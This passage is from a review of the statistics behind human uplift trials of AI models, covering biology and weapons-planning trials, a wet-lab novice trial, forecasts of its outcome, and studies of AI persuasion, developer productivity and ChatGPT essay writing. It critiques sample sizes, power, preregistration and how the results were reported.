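With groups this small, one or two people in the control arm can change the ratio a great deal. If eight people with an AI system average 60 per cent and eight without it average 24 per cent, the ratio is 2.5. If two of the control participants had each scored 20 points higher, the control average would be 29 per cent and the ratio about 2.1. If the company had set a ratio in advance that would trigger safeguards, those two people's scores could determine whether the safeguards were triggered. A small trial can still justify precautions when other evidence points the same way, but reporting the ratio as 2.53 implies more precision than the data can provide.

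Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial of their own, in which 57 novices answered biology questions and did computing tasks, and found that access to language models made them "4.16× more accurate". That number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, or between three and four times as high. Reading an odds ratio this way overstates the improvement more when baseline accuracy is higher. If the control arm were right half the time, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81 per cent accuracy with the models, or 1.6 times as high. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, repeated the figure as "roughly 4x more accurate".

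The 57 participants also did different tasks. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered all the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without the models. If the researchers met their targets, these ten produced nearly 400 answers. The other 47 did the computing tasks, usually one each. This design gives good evidence of how much the models helped the ten, but much weaker evidence about novices in general. Most of the ten were paid in-person staff, and some participants had previously worked on testing language models.

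The researchers made several decisions while the trial was running, and they mention no preregistration. They stopped collecting data early for one set of questions because some participants had found the questions online. They added Claude Opus 4 when it came out, about halfway through. On one task, the instructions left out a required section, so the graders dropped three of the ten scoring criteria. This task was also the only one of the eight sets in which people with the models did not do better. The researchers suggest that this was because every participant had received the key scientific paper, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result.

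These decisions are unlikely to have created the overall effect. People with the models did better on seven of the eight sets, often by a wide margin. This is expected, because on most sets the models alone scored higher than the novices who used them, so a novice could gain a lot by copying the model's answer. The trial therefore adds less to ordinary benchmark results than its size suggests. It shows that novices can pass on many of a model's correct answers, but not that they acquire a skill they could use.

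Two of the paper's other findings are weaker. Novices with the models beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had at least an hour and a half. The paper also states that 89.6 per cent of participants with the models "reported little difficulty" in getting around safeguards. The researchers had a language model search participants' written comments for complaints about refusals, and counted anyone who had not complained as having had no difficulty. The percentages in this part fit a total of 77, more than the number of people in the trial, so the analysis seems to have counted some people more than once.

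### Amazon's decision rule

Amazon tried to limit this kind of flexibility by writing a rule for what would count as uplift. In the trial that Gupta and colleagues describe, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote attack plans, each involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Another group stopped after planning without the model, and a third had the model from the start. Each plan's scores drew on four to six assessments by experts who did not know which plans involved the model.

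This design allows two comparisons in each field. One compares plans written with the model from the start with all the plans written without it on the first day. The other compares the first group's plans before and after revision. Under Amazon's rule, the model provides "material uplift" if at least one measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10 per cent of the measure's scale. Only the radiological field met this standard.

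The rule protects well against false positives. The correction accounts for the number of measures, the 10 per cent minimum rules out effects too small to matter, and a chance result would have to appear in both comparisons to count. Requiring both also compensates for a weakness in the second comparison. The first group had up to four more hours to work on its plans on the second day, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so plans may have improved just because people spent longer on them. In the chemical field, the model appeared to improve the operational side of plans only on revision, which the extra time could explain.

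This protection increases the chance of missing a real effect. The paper does not report how many tests the correction covers, but grading five stages of a plan on every measure would produce about 29 scores in a field. With 45 people using the model and about 90 in the comparison group, a corrected test of one score would need a true effect of about 0.7 standard deviations to have 80 per cent power, compared with about 0.5 without the correction. If each comparison had 80 per cent power and the two were independent, a real effect would pass both only 64 per cent of the time. Because passing on one measure is enough, a model that improves every part of a plan has many more chances to pass than one that helps with a single difficult stage.

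Requiring an effect in both comparisons could also hide a dangerous pattern. A model might be very useful to someone starting from nothing but add little to an existing plan, or the reverse. In at least one field, Gupta and colleagues found that the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. They argue that researchers should measure both kinds of help because they are different. That is a good reason to report both, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that ignores either one when it occurs alone.

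The 10 per cent minimum is least suitable for unlikely outcomes. Several measures are experts' estimates of the probability that a plan would succeed, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. If the model raised that estimate from 2 to 8 per cent, the risk would be four times as high, but the increase would not count. In one field, the technical experts' average estimate for the worst outcome was under 3 per cent even with the model, so an increase of 10 points was always unlikely. On OpenAI's 1-to-10 scale, the minimum would be 0.9 points, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would have just missed it, whether or not the gain was statistically significant. The paper does not explain the choice of 10 per cent.

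Gupta and colleagues call their criteria pre-specified and recommend defining them before data collection, but they do not name a public registration. Outsiders therefore cannot check when Amazon set the 10 per cent minimum, chose the measures or decided to require both comparisons.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model further to address the radiological result and updated its content filters. In follow-up tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The changes may well have worked, but the radiological field was the only one of four in which the model had exceeded the threshold, so some drop on a retest was likely even without them. Retesting the original model alongside the modified one would have shown how much of the drop came from the new safeguards.

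## Trials in working laboratories

Someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. It is unclear how much of this knowledge a language model can pass on. A few teams have therefore moved uplift studies into the laboratory, where novices attempt low-risk exercises that require skills similar to those needed for riskier work.

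### Two pilots

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and gave them a common three-day exercise. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with the AI system and one without it finished the exercise on the first attempt. The earlier example of a trial with five people per arm used these figures, which gave a one-sided p-value of about 0.26. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five people with the AI system succeeded, compared with one of the four remaining control participants.

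Everyone who failed could try again. After two attempts, four of five participants had succeeded with the AI system and three of five without it, which gives a p-value of 0.5. However, the paper also reports that only one more control participant succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the control total two of five. With only five people per group, this one-person discrepancy changes the control group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

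The second attempt is also hard to interpret because an expert stepped in when participants got stuck, for example to help them word another prompt. Both groups could get this help, so the final totals partly measure what people can do with an expert nearby. The help was reasonable in a pilot because it kept people going and let the researchers watch every stage. But it probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and the researchers warn against taking the control group's success rate at face value.

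Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller pilot from 2024, in which eight people did basic laboratory exercises. The company found no evidence of uplift, but people in both groups did surprisingly well, and an AI system can't help much if nearly everyone succeeds without it. If the eight people were split evenly, the result would have been statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeeded and all four in the other failed. Anthropic said the pilot was not strong evidence either way, and it co-sponsored a larger trial.

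The Los Alamos team doubts that formal hypothesis testing suits these studies. It also thought its own exercise had been too easy, and recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group could complete. The larger trial included such a task, which turned out to be too hard.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks. According to METR, an AI evaluation organisation where one of the trial's authors works, the trial cost $1.9 million (about $12,400 per participant)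 and took a team of four more than a year.

An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm, using a public source of random numbers. The settings were registered in advance so that nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. People in the AI arm could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. For the control arm, the team blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Four control participants later said they had used AI during the study, and seven did not answer the question. Leaving out those four changed none of the conclusions. The study therefore largely avoided having control participants quietly use a chatbot at home.

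Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Two coordinators with no part in the analysis collected the samples and shuffled those from both arms together before testing. Most outcomes were instrument readings with a fixed pass mark, which left less room for judgement than grading a written plan.

The primary outcome, which the team had named in advance as the main test, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and a production task. Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the control arm (6.6 per cent) did so. The risk ratio, which is the AI arm's rate divided by the control arm's, was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI access cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI access raising it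 to about 2.6 times the control rate.

### How the trial lost its power

The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent in the control arm and 40.4 per cent in the AI arm. With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90 per cent power to detect that difference. At those rates, there would have been about 14 completions in the control arm and 31 in the AI arm, but there were nine in the whole trial.

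The planning simulations, based on pilot work, put the control arm's success rates at 53 per cent for cell culture, 58.5 per cent for cloning and 42 per cent for production. The actual rates were 55, 18 and 12 per cent. The cell culture estimate was close, although the paper describes performance on this task as much better than expected. The other two estimates were far too high, and the errors compounded because the primary outcome required success on all three tasks.

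With five completions in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the control arm's actual performance, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. That estimate may be too high, because the exact test they used would detect such a rise only about a quarter of the time. A task that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes provides little information about the difference between arms. In cell culture, where about half the control participants succeeded, the same odds ratio would have been significant about 60 per cent of the time.

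The confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, so the 22-point gain in the plan is not plausible for these novices, tasks and models. But a doubling of a low completion rate remains possible, and that could matter for a rare and very harmful outcome.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows the share of trial participants expected to complete all three core tasks.

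| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| The team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Many accounts of the trial say that it surprised the experts, and the forecasters did clearly overestimate how many people with AI would finish. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the completion rate in the AI arm runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16 per cent. It is less clear that the forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the completion rate, and the trial's results do not rule out a doubling.

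The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, but there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single trial about who forecasts best.

In a broader study, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts covering 100 research projects, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, but expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. A team that bases its sample size on the effect experts expect will therefore tend to recruit too few people. If the median forecast for the Active Site trial had been right, the trial would have had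 roughly 70 per cent power, not 90.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change seems reasonable, since the trial showed that the tasks were harder for novices than most forecasters had thought but provided much less evidence about the effect of AI.

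### Preregistration in practice

Hong and colleagues registered the trial twice on AsPredicted, an online registry, first before participants started work and again after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who had been in which arm. The second registration contained the statistical analysis plan. The team also made several changes along the way.

| Decision | Timing | Effect |
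|---|---|---|
| One-sided z-test | Registered before the start | Made a benefit easier to detect than a two-sided test would |
| Easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 | Let more people try the core tasks |
| Lower yield required for partial success in cloning | Before anyone submitted a sample | None on the primary outcome |
| Fisher's exact test instead of the z-test | In the analysis plan, before unblinding | Made significance harder to reach |
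| Pass mark for the production task cut to a fifth of its original level | After the trial, before unblinding | Could only add completions |

The team saw that success was rare overall, so it eased the warm-up standard and changed the statistical test. Such changes can be a sign of analytic flexibility, but the team did not know which arm they would favour. Blinding makes it much harder to use these adjustments to produce a particular result, though it does not prevent them.

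The new pass mark for the production task matters most because it affected the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues say they changed the mark because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, and that they set the new mark at a level their own staff could achieve. The original mark would have allowed at most nine completions, so the change is unlikely to have hidden an effect.

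The change of test affected the result for cell culture, one of four secondary outcomes. In the AI arm, 53 of 77 people succeeded (69 per cent), compared with 42 of 76 in the control arm (55 per cent). Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.059. The z-test in the original registration, in its simplest form, would have given about 0.04. Hong and colleagues switched tests because so few people had succeeded, which was true of the primary outcome but not of cell culture. They committed to the stricter test before unblinding, and so lost a significant result they could have reported under their first plan.

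Both tests were one-sided because the team was looking only for a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value for cell culture, to about 0.1.

Hong and colleagues also chose not to correct for testing four secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task involved a different skill. But they still ran four tests, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125.

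That matters for the one secondary result that reached significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI arm and 62.5 per cent of the control arm succeeded at cell culture (p = 0.025). This would not pass the corrected threshold. The comparison is also less secure than the one among all participants, because people decide for themselves whether to keep coming, and their decision may depend on how the work is going and which tools they have. Any resulting bias is probably limited, since the analysis dropped 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and two of those dropped from each arm had succeeded. A blinded committee decided whom to include. The analysis was a supporting one, however, and the main analysis of cell culture was not significant.

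Both registrations, the analysis plan and the code are public, so outsiders can check all this, which they cannot do with Amazon's criteria.

### The "modest performance benefit"

According to the paper's abstract, the models did not substantially increase completion but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The primary outcome does not support the claim of a benefit, which is based on results from cell culture and from several exploratory analyses.

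The best known of these is an estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Because completions were rare, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions and gives a probability for each possible size of effect. The model used the results of each task to refine the estimates for the others, and it allowed for differences in skill between participants. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range if the model is right. The interval's upper limit happens to match that of the confidence interval for the primary outcome, but the two intervals describe different quantities. Under the model, the probability of any benefit is 85.5 per cent.

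The researchers decided on this analysis afterwards and chose the model from four candidates by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The other models gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Across the five tasks, the AI arm had 150 successes out of a possible 385 and the control arm 129 out of 380, so the success rate was about 15 per cent higher with AI. The model's estimate of 1.42 is larger partly because it describes an imagined new task, and the harder tasks, with few successes, can produce large ratios. It is also the average of a lopsided distribution, which a few very high values pull upwards.

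Another analysis broke four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but the steps are no more independent than the five tasks in OpenAI's trial. Participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. The researchers also estimated, for each task, the probability that AI helped people get further. The estimates ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, which, with weak starting assumptions, correspond roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04.

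Some of the early steps, such as reporting that one had started a task or requesting any materials, correct or not, also measure activity more than skill. In the cloning task, people with AI made their first request sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm. The team had registered one partial-success milestone per task in advance, which is a cleaner test. The AI arm did better on three of the four milestones and was almost level with the control arm on the fourth, but none of the differences was significant.

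The evidence that AI made people faster at cell culture is stronger. The analysis plan included this outcome, though as an exploratory one, and the p-value was 0.02. People in the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average. But this average counts those who never succeeded as taking the whole study period, so part of the six days reflects the AI arm's higher success rate.

The combined evidence makes a small benefit more likely than not, especially in cell culture. It is a good reason to run another trial with cell culture as a primary outcome, but it does not confirm the benefit.

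Summaries of the trial tend to lose these distinctions. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes the 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in "step-by-step advancement", although it comes from data on whether people completed whole tasks. Even Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the completion rates of 5 and 7 per cent and then a "best estimate" between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the Bayesian model, and the confidence interval from the registered analysis is much wider. The number of steps also differs, with 17 in the summary and 22 in the paper.

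### Why the models helped so little

If AI really did little for these novices, the models may have given bad advice, the novices may have used them badly, or text may be a poor way to teach manual skills. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the last explanation. During the study, people in the AI arm came to think that the models had helped them less, while people in the control arm became more convinced that AI would have helped.

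Hong and colleagues also found that heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, which they argue counts against a simple relationship between use and success. The evidence for this is weak, because the estimated odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship remains possible. People also chose how much to use the models, and those having difficulty may have asked more questions.

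*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. The analysis found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. The analysis does not show how much better novices would do with more accurate advice, because it included no new laboratory trials.

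### Evidence on newer models

The trial's results don't show what current models can do for novices. Participants in the AI arm began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all now well out of date. The treatment also changed in the trial's last weeks, when participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. METR counted four launches of leading models while the trial was running.

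No laboratory trial with stronger models appears to have been published since. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the 153-person trial as its evidence on how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. Active Site has said it will repeat the study. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a repeat in 2026, and the median prediction was that 7 per cent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. A trial with about 75 people per arm could not distinguish that rate from the 2025 result.

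The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has done its own laboratory studies but published little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a full estimate only for a writing task. The odds that a non-expert would write a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that, with a language model, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". That statement cannot show uplift without a success rate for a control arm. In the Active Site trial, for example, some novices completed all the core tasks with AI, but slightly more did so without it.

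The institute also commissioned a newer trial of similar size, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. This randomised trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and tested 157 participants on cybersecurity challenges.

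## Studies of persuasion, productivity and thinking

The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. Testing whether a chatbot can change someone's opinion costs far less, because participants can talk to it at home for ten minutes and answer the same questions before and after. Persuasion studies can therefore be very large, while studies of skilled work or brain activity are often tiny.

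Sample sizes vary widely across three studies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested political persuasion on 76,977 people, and *Science* published the results in December 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested AI coding tools on 16 software developers. At $150 an hour for nearly 500 hours of work, the developers' pay alone came to about $74,000, or $4,600 each. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays.

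| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Kosmyna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 UK adults | 16 developers | 54 people, 18 in the last session |
| Unit of analysis | The participant, but the model or the prompt for some conclusions | The task (246 in all, about 15 per developer) | The participant, in three groups of 18 |
| Main outcomes | One attitude scale | Time taken per task | Brain connectivity, essay language, grades, recall, sense of ownership |
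| Preregistration | All three experiments | None mentioned in the methods section | None mentioned in the abstract or on the project page |
| Repeated since | By the same team and by others | By METR, which calls the new data unreliable | No replication found |

### A large programme on political persuasion

In the three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

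With this many people, even very small differences are measurable. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. A comparison that precise has 80 per cent power to detect a difference of only 0.3 points, so the estimate is unlikely to be greatly exaggerated. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised the average shift more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

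Some of the conclusions rest on far fewer units than the 76,977 participants. The researchers tested whether bigger models are more persuasive by estimating one effect for each of 17 models and fitting a line through the results. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. But among the models whose developers had finished training them by their own methods, which are the ones most people use, the estimate was 0.3 points, with an interval from -1.2 to 1.9. Recruiting thousands more participants would probably not narrow that interval much, mainly because there are few such models and they differ in many ways. Similarly, the correlation between the number of factual claims a model made and its persuasiveness came from comparing eight prompting strategies. It was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

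Hackenburg and colleagues report that they registered the test of the trend across all models, but not the separate estimates for the two kinds of model. They also conclude that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, may matter more for persuasion than size does. Their most striking evidence is a 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o, which is more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But this compares the largest gap they saw, from a single pair of models, with an average trend.

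### Repeating the persuasion experiments

Much of the same team then ran four more preregistered experiments with newer models and 6,923 participants (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6). This is a better test of the idea that information drives persuasion than the earlier correlation, because the researchers controlled the AI's output. However, short, slow replies differ from long, fast ones in more than the number of facts they contain.

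These experiments also have a small sample inside the large one. In the fourth experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Only 18 canvassers, all from one fundraising firm, held the 1,020 conversations on the human side. The result is therefore good evidence about those 18 people but weaker evidence about canvassers in general.

The results of an earlier meta-analysis seem to conflict with this. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, p = 0.53). But seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Chance doesn't explain about three-quarters of the variation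 between results, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or setting. Hölbling and colleagues report that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together account for 82 per cent of the differences between studies. With only 12 estimates, such an analysis can fit the data well by chance, and none of the three factors was significant alone.

The most informative repetition is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a preregistered experiment by a different team with 3,160 American voters. Some participants had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, much as in the British experiments, and it moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a separate online survey by the same researchers, the effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another.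 The basic finding therefore holds with new teams and participants, but the size of the effect can more than double from one sample and model to the next. The confidence interval from any single experiment does not account for that variation.

A survey experiment can measure very precisely what happens once a persuasive conversation starts, but a larger one would still not show how often such conversations occur. Velez and colleagues designed their main comparison to test this. For eight weeks, another group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as the single open conversation. Four in ten people in this group never saw a mention of basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more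 openings.

The estimate of 0.034 is uncertain. It is significant on the one-sided test that the researchers used, but a two-sided p-value would be almost exactly 0.05. The analysis included 2,566 people, more than twenty times the median sample in the uplift studies described earlier. Even so, if the true effect is as large as the estimate, the trial had only about 60 per cent power to detect it.

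### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues asked each developer to list real tasks in a software project they knew well, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

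The size of that estimate depends on a statistical adjustment. A simple comparison of average times puts the slowdown at 34 per cent. But before the coin flip, the developers had forecast how long each job would take, and by chance the jobs where AI was allowed looked slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts reduces the figure to 19 per cent. Other methods of analysis also showed a slowdown. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, but they caution that they lacked the statistical power to test so many.

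Comparing developers with themselves over many tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it can't make up for having only 16 of them, because the effect of AI may vary from one developer to another. Suppose AI helps some and hinders others, and the individual effects have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Even if every developer did thousands of tasks, the average for 16 people would have a standard error of 5 points. A 95 per cent interval for developers in general would extend about 11 points either side of that average, and only adding more developers could narrow it.

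Even that calculation assumes that METR drew the 16 developers at random, but METR found them through its professional networks and by approaching active contributors to large projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the researchers think this familiarity left less for AI to add. More tasks from these developers would give a more precise estimate for this unusual group, but wouldn't show whether it applies to other developers.

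A trial at Google had six times as many participants but only one task. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI made the 96 engineers about 21 per cent faster at that complex task, with a wide confidence interval. The result is weak evidence of how AI affects other work. Both trials could be right, because the engineers, tools and work differed.

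### METR's attempt to repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI made the returning developers 18 per cent faster, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

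Neither speed-up is statistically significant, but the change from the first trial probably is. A rough comparison of the original result with the one for the new developers gives a p-value of about 0.03. The obvious explanation is that the tools had improved a lot, but the projects were also more varied, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

METR also considers the new data unreliable because developers were avoiding work without AI. More were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of those tasks. The people and tasks that AI helps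 most were therefore disappearing from the data, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimate.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a LessWrong post, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. It is unclear how much difference this made, and for the second trial the answer depends on assumptions about data nobody has. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates speed-ups of between 5 and 25 per cent depending on the assumptions, compared with 6 per cent overall in METR's own figures.

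Random assignment does not fix this, because it balances only the people and tasks that enter the trial. Other human uplift studies will probably have the same problem as people get used to working with AI and become reluctant to join a control arm. METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by having everyone do the same task with AI and randomly assigning each person an older or a newer model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older model achieved in eight. Nobody had to give up AI, but the design measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how people would do without AI.

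Much larger datasets exist for software work, but they are not randomised. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes one company's records of 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen with AI, while the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. These records cover a far wider range of people and jobs than METR could study. They also show problems for colleagues that timing one person's task may miss. However, teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from other teams in ways the records do not capture.

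### Essay writing with ChatGPT

In the MIT study, one group of 18 wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and a third with no tools. Each person did three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions, so ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

Kosmyna and colleagues estimated brain connectivity, meaning how closely the activity at different electrodes was linked. They report that it was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in people who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. When this group wrote unaided in the fourth session, some connectivity measures remained low. They propose the term "cognitive debt" for a possible lasting harm from relying on AI.

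In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) mainly object that the study made a very large number of comparisons with very few people. The brain analysis alone involved up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, which without a correction would give about 50 false positives if the groups did not differ. Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons in places, but the critics could not tell how strictly, or whether the correction covered every test. Some results for individual essay topics are based on two to four essays per group.

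The critics also calculate that the study needed about 159 people for 95 per cent power to detect a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, and the usual 80 per cent would require about 100. A study with 54 people would detect such an effect roughly half the time, so its statistically significant estimates would be about 1.4 times too large on average.

The fourth session is the weakest part of the evidence, although the idea of a lasting debt depends on it most. Only 18 people took part. They wrote on topics they had already written about, and nobody repeated a topic with the same tool as before, so lingering effects of ChatGPT are hard to separate from the effects of practice. Stanković and colleagues also found that the paper reports in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately in this session, and in another that they quoted less accurately.

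Stanković and colleagues are wrong to take a non-significant difference as evidence of no effect. The search engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools, but two groups of 18 are too small to rule out an effect. The critics are more convincing when they say that reciting a sentence is a poor measure of learning. The ChatGPT group's difficulty quoting their essays is one of the more believable findings, but it may only mean that people remember less of a text they did not compose.

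MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage* lists CNN, *Nature* and *The New Yorker* among the outlets that covered the study. In *Time*, Chow mentioned the small sample and lack of peer review, but also wrote that the paper suggested AI could harm learning, especially in younger users. The participants came from a few neighbouring universities, so the study could not usefully compare age groups.

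Two of the researchers, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), objected to some of the coverage. Their FAQ for *Your Brain on ChatGPT* asks journalists not to use words such as "harm", "brain rot" and "brain damage", and the project page calls the conclusions preliminary. The paper's abstract is less cautious and leaves out most of the caveats. It states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months and raises concerns about the long-term effects on education.

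*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on people's reliance on AI for mental work, still listed the study as a preprint in September 2026. One search of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no replication and no formal reply to the criticism.

### Direct replications of other effects

The most frequently repeated finding in this area is that a conversation with an AI system can benefit people by reducing their belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported this in 2024, and Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine such trials in which the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message.

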